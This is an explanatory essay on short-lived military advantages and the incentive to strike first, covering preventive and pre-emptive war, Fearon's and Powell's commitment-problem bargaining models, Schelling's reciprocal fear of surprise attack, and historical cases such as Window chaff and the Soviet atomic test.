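# Short-lived advantages and the incentive to strike first

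## What a short-lived advantage is and how it ends

A short-lived advantage is a military or technical lead that a state expects to lose. The lead may come from a new weapon, a cracked code, a faster mobilisation or an ally that will soon drop out, and it may last for weeks or for years. Strategists and historians study such leads because a government that could win something by force today, but believes it could not next year, has a reason to act now that it would not have if its lead were permanent.

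Suppose two neighbouring states quarrel over a strait. Engineers in one find a software flaw in the other's air-defence radars that lets them blank the screens for several hours, long enough for bombers to reach every air base in the country. They also know that the neighbour has bought new radars and better missiles, and that its crews will finish installing them in about six months. The state that knows of the flaw is the *holder* of the short-lived advantage, and its neighbour is the *rival*. The holder can act, by using the flaw or threatening to use it while it still works, but this may start a war that would otherwise never have happened. If it waits, it will face a better-defended neighbour in six months and may have to fight later on worse terms.

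### The terms

The six months are a *window*, a period in which one side has an advantage that it expects to lose. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Van Evera dates this use of the word to the 1970s and sorts windows in several ways. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack, and a window of vulnerability is a growing weakness in defence. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness has both. Some windows last for years because they come from unequal economic growth or a slow arms build-up. Others last for weeks, as when one state's army mobilises faster than its neighbour's. Diplomacy can also open a window, when a state briefly has more allies than usual.

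A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes because it expects the balance to be worse later. The holder makes one if it bombs the rival's air bases in the fifth month because the new radars arrive in the sixth, even if the rival had no plans to attack. A *pre-emptive attack* is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack. The rival makes one if it hears of the flaw, sees the holder's crews loading bombs and fires missiles at the runways that night.

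People often confuse pre-emptive and preventive attacks because both attackers reason that attacking now is better than later. Levy, in *Preventive War*, separates them by what the attacker wants. The pre-emptor does not want a war but feels that it has no choice, while the preventer wants one in the short term to avoid the risk of a war under less favourable conditions. Van Evera separates them by who has the incentive to attack. An advantage to moving first gives both sides that incentive, but when power is shifting, only the declining side wants an early war, and the rising side would much rather put it off. Other writers call an attack pre-emptive if the threat is immediate and preventive if it is remote. Van Evera objects that this leaves the motive unclear, and the remedy depends on the motive. Better warning of an attack reduces the danger when both sides fear a first blow, but it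 does nothing for a state whose lead is shrinking.

A *first-strike advantage* is how much better a side does by attacking first than by being attacked first. If a side would lose ten aircraft in a war it began and ninety in a war its rival began, its first-strike advantage is eighty aircraft. This is separate from the window. If a state with a temporary lead in tanks would win a war in the third month whoever fires first, it has a window but hardly any first-strike advantage. Two states with unprotected bombers parked in rows each have a large first-strike advantage, which may last for decades.

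*Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even in a tense crisis. Two states that keep all their aircraft in deep shelters can mobilise, trade threats and recall their ambassadors without either air force gaining by taking off first. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, from the University of Maryland's security-studies centre (CISSM), describes a crisis as an intermediate point between peace and war, in which military preparations can interfere with diplomacy.

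Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, gives a narrower, nuclear version. A crisis is stable as long as the fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither side a reason, real or perceived, to fire its own nuclear weapons first. Perception counts because a government may strike for an advantage it only imagines. Acton distinguishes crisis stability from first-strike stability, which depends on the technical qualities of the forces, such as the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of the missiles aimed at them. Cold War analysts put great effort into modelling these qualities, partly because they could quantify them. Acton treats first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because panic, bad advice and garbled messages can also push a leader to fire.

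*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines at sea provide it because they can still fire after an enemy has destroyed every silo and air base on land. A country can own nuclear weapons and still lack this capability if the weapons would not survive an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter responded to a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that even if the bombers stood at ten different places, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it.

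### Three ways an advantage ends

An advantage can end because the rival catches up, and the holder may know that this will happen but have little idea when. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test, which the National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019) dates to 29 August 1949. American officials knew that the monopoly would not last but badly overestimated how long it would. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* put the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. According to the National Security Archive, intelligence analysts repeated the 1953 date three days before President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

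A short-lived advantage can also end because the rival finds a counter. Early in the Second World War, German aircraft dropped mines set off by a ship's magnetism. On the evening of 22 November 1939, one came down by parachute on the mudflats near Shoeburyness, in Essex. A naval team disarmed it at low tide the next day and, according to the Australian War Memorial, sent the intact fuse to the physicist Albert Wood, who took it apart. The British responded with "degaussing", running an electric current through cables around the hull to cancel the ship's magnetic field. A newspaper article of August 1940, *"De-gaussing" Ships in New Zealand*, claimed that no ship with the equipment had yet fallen victim to a magnetic mine. That was wartime publicity, and a correspondent quoted in The Engineer's *November 1945* claimed only a high degree of immunity. The captured fuse sped up work that had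 already begun. The same correspondent traced the groundwork to British research on the magnetism of ships, which went along with Britain's own work on magnetic mines.

In the third ending, the holder reveals the capability by using it, and the rival then copies it or closes the gap. During the same war, British scientists found that a cloud of metal strips, each about half as long as the radar's wavelength, would fill an enemy screen with false echoes. IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2020) explains that the Royal Air Force held back the technique, code-named "Window", because it feared that German scientists would find the strips on the ground, understand them at once and use them against Britain, which had no defence. German scientists had reached the same idea independently, and Hermann Goering, the head of the Luftwaffe, forbade its use for much the same reason. According to the Science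 Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*, neither side was sure whether the other knew.

The RAF finally dropped the strips over Hamburg in July 1943, about 92 million in one night. The historian Alfred Price estimated that the RAF would have lost fifty aircraft in the raid at the usual rate, and that the foil saved about thirty-five of them. The strips kept working for the rest of the war even though they were no longer secret, which helps correct the fear that had kept them in store.

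When a rival can catch up or develop a counter, the holder of an advantage has a reason to act soon. Each month of delay brings the rival closer to finishing, and an advantage still unused by then is worth nothing to the holder. But if the capability would last until its first use exposed it, the holder loses nothing by waiting and should save it for an important occasion. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod 1979) identifies this second problem in the use of cracked codes, double agents, spies and new weapons. Surprise usually risks revealing the means used to achieve it, so the owner has to judge whether to take that risk now or keep the means for something more important.

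Most real capabilities are subject to more than one of these pressures. In the radar example, the new equipment will arrive in six months whatever the holder does, and the rival's engineers will start looking for the flaw the same night a screen first goes blank. The holder therefore has six months at most to use the advantage and will very likely be able to use it only once.

### What counts as a strike

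A strike can take several forms besides bombing. The holder's engineers could quietly sabotage the rival's radar software so that sets fail now and then, and hope that the rival blames the manufacturer. A larger cyberattack could blank every screen for one night, with no aircraft in the air, to show what is possible. The holder could also make a coercive threat without firing a shot, telling the rival's government in private that its air defences do not work and that it had better leave the strait. To make the threat believable, however, the holder has to reveal something that may help the rival find the flaw.

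A more forceful option is a limited attack on a single target, such as Israel's raids on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, both of which Levy lists as preventive. Levy adds that a limited strike can grow into all-out war if the target hits back, so a government that orders one has to consider the possible war as well as the strike itself. The most extreme option is for the holder to start a war deliberately.

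Writers differ on which actions to include. Levy limits "preventive war" to military force against a military threat, and treats covert action, rearmament and new alliances as alternatives to it. That definition suits someone who wants to explain wars, but a wider range is more useful for studying what a fading advantage tempts a state to do, because a government that would never start a war might still order a sabotage operation. Van Evera's account of windows also includes diplomacy that accepts a higher risk of war without seeking one.

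Nuclear strategy has the same range. Acton argues that a state which fears a nuclear attack is more likely to use a few weapons to frighten its opponent into backing down than to attempt a large strike on the opponent's arsenal. The economist Thomas Schelling, best known for his work on making deterrence stable, also worked on using nuclear weapons to coerce. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that he sent President Kennedy a paper on the subject at the height of the Berlin crisis.

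Raising the alert level of one's forces can look to the other side like the start of a strike. Acton notes that in August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States put five bomber bases on higher alert and then dispersed aircraft from them. Dispersing aircraft protects them but can also alarm the opponent.

### From Thucydides to the 1950s

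The idea is much older than the terms now used for it. Thucydides wrote that the underlying cause of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Van Evera collects later examples of the same reasoning. Cato urged Rome to destroy Carthage while it was weak, in case it rose again. Frederick the Great attacked Austria in 1740, partly to exploit its weakness after the death of the emperor Charles VI. The best-known critic of this reasoning is Bismarck, whom Levy quotes as saying that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death."

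Nuclear weapons shifted attention from a neighbour's slow rise to the first hours of a war. By the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower and many analysts had come to regard surprise as the decisive factor in a future world war (Wilson 2019, *Keynes Goes Nuclear*). Eisenhower told reporters in 1954 to multiply the effect of Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter's group at RAND, a research organisation with Air Force funding, studied how easily a Soviet attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. Its September 1956 report recommended shelters, dispersal and, above all, getting aircraft into the air within minutes of an alarm. By October 1957 the commander of the bomber force was placing up to a third of it on fifteen-minute alert.

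Launching bombers at every warning created another danger, because they would also take off at false warnings. Wohlstetter proposed a procedure called "fail-safe", in which crews flew to a set point and went no further without a special order. When the National Security Council heard about it in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets, unsure what the approaching aircraft meant, might launch their own attack. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly raised a similar concern that month. He had read that American bombers had taken off in response to radar echoes from meteorites and flocks of birds, and he imagined two air fleets meeting over the Arctic, each believing the other was attacking.

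That same year, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling turned the worry into a model in which each side's fear of the other's fear raises the chance of war. Wohlstetter soon followed with an essay on the balance of terror, insisting that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second". Later strategists treated the two arguments as one doctrine, that protected weapons make for a stable peace. Wilson disputes that history, arguing that Schelling took the idea of stability from the Keynesian models of national income he had trained on as an economist, and that Wohlstetter and others then attached it to proposals for basing bombers that they had worked out years before.

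The older worry about losing a lead, which Sparta had, had less theory behind it. Historians had long called particular wars "preventive", but according to Van Evera, scholars began to discuss windows as a general cause of war only in the 1980s. In the 1990s political scientists formalized the worry as a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

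## Why a state that expects to lose its advantage may attack now

Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a fading advantage does not by itself explain why a state attacks. War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. The rival also wants to avoid an attack while it is weak, and could offer the stronger state concessions now and more later. Anyone who attributes an attack to a shrinking lead therefore has to explain why the rival could not prevent it with concessions.

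### The bargain that both sides prefer to war

Fearon imagines two people who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20), so neither will accept less than that. Any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight. Such splits exist because fighting would waste $40 between them.

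The same holds when one side is much stronger. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, the holder's chance of winning a war is p, and the costs of war, as shares of the prize, are cA for the holder and cB for the rival. War is worth p − cA to the holder and 1 − p − cB to the rival, so both prefer any division that gives the holder more than p − cA and less than p + cB. If the holder would win four times in five and each side's costs are a tenth of the prize, any division that gives the holder between 0.7 and 0.9 is better than war for both. A strong state should therefore be able to get most of what it wants by threatening war.

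Fearon's argument assumes that states do not enjoy all-or-nothing gambles and that they can divide the prize. He doubts that many prizes are indivisible, since governments can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even two states that cannot split a prize could hold a lottery for it, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But nothing would make the loser hand over the prize.

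To avoid a fight, the two sides must also roughly agree on who would win. If both people in the $100 game are certain of victory, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them. Fearon traces such disagreements to private information and the temptation to bluff, his other main explanation of war. A secret advantage makes this problem worse. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan was stronger than Russia's leaders believed, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, the state that has found a flaw in its neighbour's radars can't reveal the flaw without helping its neighbour fix it.

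### Why the bargain fails when power shifts

Suppose both sides know everything about each other's forces and bargain over the strait again every year. The neighbour is weak this year but will be stronger next year, when its new radars are working. To avoid an attack, it promises the holder a generous share of the strait's traffic and tolls forever. But next year it will have both the power and a reason to demand better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. The holder foresees this and discounts the promise.

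A declining state may attack even if it does not expect its rival to attack later. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. Neither state has to be greedy or dishonest, and Fearon assumes that the states understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. He gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil.

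The holder has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, the rival would gain nothing by growing stronger, and the holder would have no need to fight this year. But fighting will be a bad choice next year, once the holder has lost its advantage, and the rival knows that.

Van Evera's central hypothesis about windows of opportunity and vulnerability, in *Causes of War*, is that war becomes more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. He argues that such shifts encourage preventive attacks and riskier diplomacy. They also make agreements worth less to a declining state if it expects the other side to become strong enough to break them. Fearon wrote that Van Evera was the only scholar he knew of who had examined this problem of trust at any length in connection with preventive war.

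### The condition for attack

A shift in power does not always prevent a bargain. Powell works out when it does by comparing how much the rising side could credibly offer with what the declining side could get by fighting.

Let p1 be the holder's chance of winning a war this year and p2 its chance in every later year. Let d be the weight both sides put on the future, so that with d = 0.9 a gain next year counts for nine-tenths of the same gain now. If owning the whole prize forever is worth 1, then owning it this year only is worth 1 − d, and owning it from next year onwards is worth d.

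If the holder attacks now and wins, it keeps the whole prize for good. Attacking is therefore worth p1 − cA.

If the holder waits, the rival can give it at most the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1 − d. From next year the rival could get 1 − p2 − cB by fighting, and it will never settle for less than that. This leaves the holder at most p2 + cB in the later years, which count for d. The holder attacks if

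p1 − cA > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cB).

With p1 = 0.8, both costs at 0.1 and d = 0.9, attacking is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9(p2 + 0.1), or 0.19 + 0.9p2. If the holder expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.8 to a p2 below about 0.57, no promise the rival could keep would be worth as much as an attack, and war becomes unavoidable.

Fearon's original version leads to war more easily because the growing side sets the terms. It takes all the benefit of peace and leaves the declining side only what that side could get by fighting, so p2 − cA replaces p2 + cB in the condition. With the same numbers, the cut-off rises to about 0.77. The table compares the two versions, assuming in both that the rival gives up the whole prize in the first year.

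| Holder's chance of winning next year | Value of waiting if the rival concedes all it credibly can (Powell) | Value of waiting if the rival sets the terms from next year (Fearon) | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

If the holder's chance of winning will fall only to 0.7, a rival that demands everything its new strength allows will provoke an attack that a more generous rival could have avoided. If the chance will fall below 0.57, even a generous rival cannot prevent an attack.

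The cut-off also depends on d, the weight on the future. With d = 0.5, it drops from 0.57 to 0.3, and with d = 0.3 the holder never attacks, because getting the whole of this year's prize is enough to keep it at peace. As d approaches 1, the cut-off approaches 0.6, where the drop in the holder's chance of winning equals the two sides' combined costs. A faster shift has the same effect as a higher d, because a rival that will catch up in a month rather than a year has only a month's worth of the prize to hand over before its promises stop being credible.

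Powell states the condition more generally. Bargaining fails when the growing side's power increases in a single period by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, war would waste 0.2 of the prize. If p2 is 0.5, the rival can secure 0.1 by fighting now or 0.4 by fighting next year, which is worth 0.36 today. The increase of 0.26 is more than the 0.2 saved by avoiding war, so the holder attacks.

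Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. He also applies it to pre-emptive attacks, since a state that decides not to strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so. The mechanism can also arise when the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands to Stalin partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

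A state that could keep its advantage may still attack if keeping it costs too much. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

### A gain has to outlast the advantage

The argument depends on the assumption that the winner keeps the prize forever, which is a strong assumption when the lead is brief. Fearon makes it explicitly, and Powell describes fighting as a way to "lock in" a share.

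Suppose instead that victory gives the holder the prize only while its advantage lasts, and that next year the two sides bargain again on terms that reflect their strength at the time. Only this year's prize is then at stake, because next year will look the same whether or not they fought. In the example, this year's prize is worth 0.1, so a four-in-five chance of winning it is worth 0.08, which is less than the cost of the war. Even if fighting cost the holder only 0.01, an attack would be worth 0.07, and the rival could beat that by handing over three-quarters of this year's prize. Whatever the numbers, the condition for attack is never met, because a chance of winning this year's prize, minus the cost of fighting, is worth less than the whole prize, which the rival can offer immediately.

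In most real cases, a victory might or might not last after the advantage is gone. Suppose that if it doesn't last, the two sides return to bargaining and the rival concedes as much as it credibly can. If the chance of winning for the state with the advantage will fall from 0.8 to 0.5, attacking is worthwhile only if the victory is at least two-thirds likely to last. If its chance will fall to 0.3 instead, a one-third likelihood is enough.

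A brief lead is therefore dangerous only when the holder can use it to gain something lasting, and its length matters much less than what the holder can do with it. If a few hours of blank radar screens give the holder time to land troops on the far side of the strait and dig in behind good defences, those hours may decide who controls it for decades. But if the holder can only crater some runways, the neighbour will fill them in, install its new radars and be more hostile afterwards.

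A state can also attack to delay its rival without conquering it. It could bomb the warehouse where the new radars are stored and so keep its lead for another year. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) treat such a limited attack as a way to make the rival less likely to catch up for a while. It would probably do less damage than a full war, but the attacker might have to repeat it. They leave limited attacks out of their model because, they argue, states would choose them for the same reasons as a decisive war.

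Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection. The theory explains why a declining state starts a war but not how the fighting solves the problem, unless it destroys the other side altogether. A rival that survives will start growing again, and its promises will be no more believable than before. The objection is weaker when the rival's new strength depends on something an attack can remove, such as a factory or high ground, and stronger when it comes from knowledge, because engineers who know how to build a radar can build another one.

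### When the shift may not come

In these examples, the state with the advantage knows that its advantage will end, and when. Real governments rarely know this, because the neighbour's radars may not work or its parliament may cancel the order.

The condition for attack still applies under uncertainty if p2 is the holder's expected chance of winning next year. Suppose that chance will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 if the radars arrive next year and will stay at 0.8 for good if they do not. If the radars are certain to arrive, the holder attacks. If they are 40 per cent likely to arrive, its expected chance of winning next year is 0.6, which is above the cut-off, and the two sides can still reach a bargain. War becomes unavoidable once the probability that the radars will arrive reaches about 47 per cent.

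Bas and Coe build this uncertainty into a model of how new weapons spread. Two states take turns making offers, and after each peaceful round, each has some chance of acquiring the new technology. War is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. Because each state acts on what it expects, it may attack to prevent a shift that would not have happened, or hold back just before a large one. Bas and Coe attribute President Truman's restraint while the Soviet Union was building its first bomb partly to his government's belief that the Soviets were still several years from finishing it.

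Bas and Coe find the opposite pattern in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, when European ships began trading muskets to Maori tribes. A tribe with muskets could not know when a ship would land near a rival without them, and could not stop the trade once one did. Early in the Musket Wars, tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave those that had none. Bas and Coe argue that these attacks were preventive. The case fits the model well because the gain could last, since an enslaved tribe could not buy muskets later.

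Bas and Coe's model also differs from Fearon's in what the declining state fears. In Fearon's model, every shift favours the same state, so the declining state fears only a worse peace. When weapons spread, the lead can pass back and forth, and a state may expect whoever is ahead next to attack. Their model shows that this expectation makes an immediate preventive attack more likely.

Uncertainty can also lead a state to wait. A later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), models a state that watches another's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and holds off attacking until success seems imminent. Waiting makes sense because the programme may stall by itself, but the watching state may miss its chance to attack, or go to war by mistake over a programme that was not close to success.

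In all these models, the shift in power is outside the two states' control. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts result from a government's decision to invest in its forces, which it could choose not to do. If the state that holds the advantage can see its rival's investment, its threat to attack should deter the rival from investing, and peace holds. If the rival can hide the investment, it may try to finish a weapon before the holder finds out. The holder knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapons programme exists.

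The record of nuclear programmes fits part of this argument. A cross-national study published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the closer a state came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the greater its risk of being attacked, especially over territory. The risk fell sharply once it had them. Opponents acting while they still could would produce this pattern. But states with dangerous enemies are also more likely to want nuclear weapons, so some of those attacks might have happened anyway.

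### Testing the logic in a laboratory

Historians can seldom measure how much weight a leader put on the future. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, avoided this problem by having people play Fearon's game for money. He anonymously paired 72 students. In each round, player A proposed how to divide one dollar, and player B accepted or rejected the offer. If B rejected it, which represented war, both players paid 20 cents and a lottery decided which of them would take the whole dollar in that round and every later one.

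Player A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent from the second round on, and both players knew it. Player B therefore held the advantage in the first round only. After each round a computer decided at random whether the pair would play another, with a 30 per cent chance for half the students and a 70 per cent chance for the other half.

In theory, B should reject every first-round offer when the game is likely to go on, and accept any offer of at least 73 cents when it is likely to end. Each session ran the full series of pairings twice. The first time, the two groups rejected first-round offers about equally often (54 and 55 per cent). The second time, with some experience, the students who expected a longer future rejected 63 per cent of offers and the others 51 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. The gap was much clearer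 for offers of 70 cents or more, which the longer-future group rejected 61 per cent of the time and the other group 35 per cent.

These results support the direction of the theory much better than its exact predictions. The theory implied that no one in the shorter-future group would reject A's offer and everyone in the other group would. Some of the unpredicted rejections in the shorter-future group make sense, because A's offers in the second run averaged 63 cents, 10 cents less than B should have accepted. Tingley could not show that generals or ministers would behave like students, though he saw no reason why the effect should reverse. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two later experiments that measured players' arousal through their skin and again supported the basic prediction about rejected offers.

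In Tingley's game, the winner of the lottery kept the dollar for as long as play continued, so his players were never in the position of a state that would lose its gains when it lost its lead.

### Objections to the model

Preventive war would make no sense if the growing side could give up some of its new strength, and Fearon accepts that it sometimes can. European powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries practised "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its neighbours gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. In the quarrel over the strait, the neighbour could cancel the radars, or install them only on its other borders. This works when governments can count, move or hand over the source of strength, but it works badly for a software fix, which the neighbour could install overnight in secret. Similarly, Bas and Coe rule out arms-control agreements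 in their model because neither side in the cases they study could watch the other closely enough to catch cheating.

Another objection is that states can show good intentions as well as promise them. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which a declining state is unsure whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. By responding with limited containment, the declining state makes false friendliness less rewarding, so real friendliness is easier to believe. Preventive war then occurs only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. This limits Fearon's argument, which takes the conflict of interest as given. Hedging helps most when power shifts slowly, because there is time for signals. A state whose lead will end in months, in a dispute over something both sides openly want, learns little from a few weeks of its rival's good behaviour.

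*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance. This criticism applies most directly to wars that start because one side misjudges the other. Under the condition worked out above, war is certain once the shift is large enough. But a government can only estimate its p2, so in practice chance still plays a part through errors in that estimate.

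Fearon and Powell also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes this assumption in one version of his model, where one faction governs and another waits for its turn. If winning a war would help the governing faction stay in power, it may prefer war to a settlement that would be better for the country as a whole. A government can therefore have reasons to use a fading advantage even when two states acting as single decision-makers would keep the peace.

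The historical evidence is harder to interpret. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war", and thinks that preventive motives have mattered more often than pre-emptive ones. Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. Fearon broadly agrees, even about 1914. He thinks Germany's fear of Russian growth made it much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war alone.

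In Fearon's model, the rival makes its demands and then waits to see whether the holder attacks. A real rival might discover the flaw in its radars, guess what the holder is planning and send its own bombers first.

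## How fear of surprise attack can make both sides strike

A rival that guesses that the holder of a short-lived advantage plans to strike may attack even if it never wanted a war, and a holder that expects this has another reason to strike early. Each government can then worry that the other fears an attack from it. In his 1958 paper on surprise attack, Schelling asked whether this worry could grow by itself until two governments that preferred peace went to war.

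### The householder and the burglar

Schelling's "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", which became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), opens with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather slip away, and the householder would gladly let him. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot and is about to fire in self-defence.

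Schelling saw the same problem between business partners who could each run off with the joint funds. A temptation too small to cause trouble alone seems as if it could grow with each round of "he thinks that I think". He asked whether it would grow between two people who calculate correctly and understand their situation.

He first tried a series of probabilities: the chance that the other man wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks I want to, the chance that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. He gave this up because each probability is a separate guess, unconnected to the others, and a person can make only as many guesses as he has the stamina for.

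Schelling gave each side a probability, P, that it will attack even though it should not. The cause could be an irrational leader, an accident or a hidden preference for war. Both sides know both probabilities. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. If only one attacks, it gets h and its victim gets −h. As long as h is less than 1, even a successful surprise attack is worth less to the attacker than peace.

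A side that waits gets 1 if the other side holds back and −h if the other side attacks. Waiting is therefore worth (1 − P) − Ph, where P is the other side's chance of attacking regardless. Striking is worth (1 − P)h, because it brings h if the other side holds back and nothing if both attack. Waiting is better as long as

P < 1 − h.

With h = 0.5, each side prefers to wait unless the chance that the other will attack exceeds 50 per cent. Suppose each side faces a 20 per cent chance of attack. Waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, so each side waits, and each can work out that the other will wait too. The chance of an attack therefore stays at 20 per cent instead of rising because each side fears the other's fear.

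Suppose one side has a 60 per cent chance of attacking. For its opponent, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2, so the opponent strikes. The first side expects this and strikes for certain, so both end up with 0.

Fear between calculating players therefore either leaves the danger at its initial level or makes attack certain. Schelling plotted the outcomes with one side's chance fixed at 20 per cent and the other's rising. Just below 50 per cent, restraint is worth about 0.25 to the steadier side and 0.55 to the more erratic one. Just above 50 per cent, both get nothing. Only the larger of the two chances matters, because both sides will strike once either is over the limit.

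He got the same result when the two sides took turns to decide. If there is a 5 per cent chance of an irrational attack at each of fourteen turns, the chance of one at some point in the crisis is slightly more than even. The side with the first turn can foresee this, so it strikes immediately rather than let the risk accumulate. A confrontation that both sides expect to be long can therefore be more dangerous at the start than one they expect to be short.

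### What a short-lived capability does to the balance

Schelling's two sides have the same payoffs, but a short-lived advantage makes them unequal. In a footnote, he gives a more general condition that covers this case. A side that would gain g by surprising the other and lose l by being surprised waits as long as the odds of an attack, P/(1 − P), stay below (1 − g)/l. The RAND economist Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used the term "critical risk" for the chance of being struck at which a side is indifferent between striking and waiting.

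In the quarrel over the strait, suppose that g and l are both 0.5 for each state before one finds the flaw in its neighbour's radars, so each has a critical risk of 1 in 2. Finding the flaw raises that state's gain from a surprise attack, g, to 0.9 and changes nothing else. For that state to hold back, the odds that its neighbour will attack must now be below 0.1/0.5, or 1 to 5, so its critical risk falls to 1 in 6.

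| Chance that the rival attacks regardless | Value to the holder of waiting | Value of striking without the flaw | Value of striking with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Suppose the holder has long put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, perhaps because it distrusts the commander of its neighbour's air force. That fear was not enough to make it strike before the discovery, but it is enough afterwards, even though the neighbour has done nothing new.

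The rival's critical risk is still 1 in 2, and it would much prefer peace. But if it learns of the flaw and knows how the holder views it, it can repeat the holder's calculation and conclude that the holder will attack. The rival would then get −0.5 by waiting and 0 by striking, so it strikes too. Both sides get 0, whereas if both had held back, the holder would have got 0.7 and the rival 0.9.

The holder is worse off than if its engineers had never found the flaw. Even if the secret is kept, striking is worth 0.72 to the holder and waiting is worth 0.70, so it risks a great deal for a tiny gain. Schelling similarly concluded that the ability to achieve surprise can harm the side that has it when the other side knows about it.

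The rival may strike even if it is unsure that the flaw exists. Suppose that its intelligence service puts the chance at 40 per cent, and that a surprise attack using the flaw would raise its loss from 0.5 to 0.9. Its critical risk then falls from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent. That is below the 40 per cent chance of such an attack, so it strikes. If the other state knows what the rival suspects, it expects this attack and strikes too, even though it has found no flaw.

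Ellsberg found the same pattern in a real proposal to place American medium-range missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add a good deal to an American first strike but do little to deter a Soviet one, because Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them on the ground. Ellsberg concluded that the critical risk would fall for both sides, so each would need less evidence of an impending attack before it preferred to strike.

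His calculation is harsher than Schelling's because he assumes that a side that decides to strike always strikes first. This assumption lowers the critical risk in the radar example from 1 in 3 to 1 in 15. A holder that could blind its neighbour's radars even while the neighbour's bombers were taking off might well think this way.

These figures leave out the preventive motive, because they give peace a value of 1 to the holder. A state that expects worse terms next year will value peace less. If peace is worth only 0.8 to the holder, an attack with the flaw is worth more than peace even if the holder has no fear of its rival. Without the flaw, the same expected decline would lower its critical risk from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent. Because the two motives add together, a government that strikes at such a moment may not know which motive led it to strike.

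### Where fears do multiply

Schelling's all-or-nothing result depends on both people calculating, and the outcome changes if the householder shoots from nerves. Suppose each man starts with a 5 per cent chance of firing, and fear adds half the chance he sees of the other man firing. The two chances push each other up and settle at 10 per cent. If fear adds nine-tenths, they settle at 50 per cent. If it adds the whole amount, they keep rising until someone fires.

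Schelling doubted that this described rational choice, since a person who calculates decides whether to shoot, not whether to become slightly more likely to shoot. But he thought a group might behave that way. If cabinet members have different thresholds for war, and chance affects who is at the meeting, then a rise in the danger makes a vote for attack more likely without making it certain.

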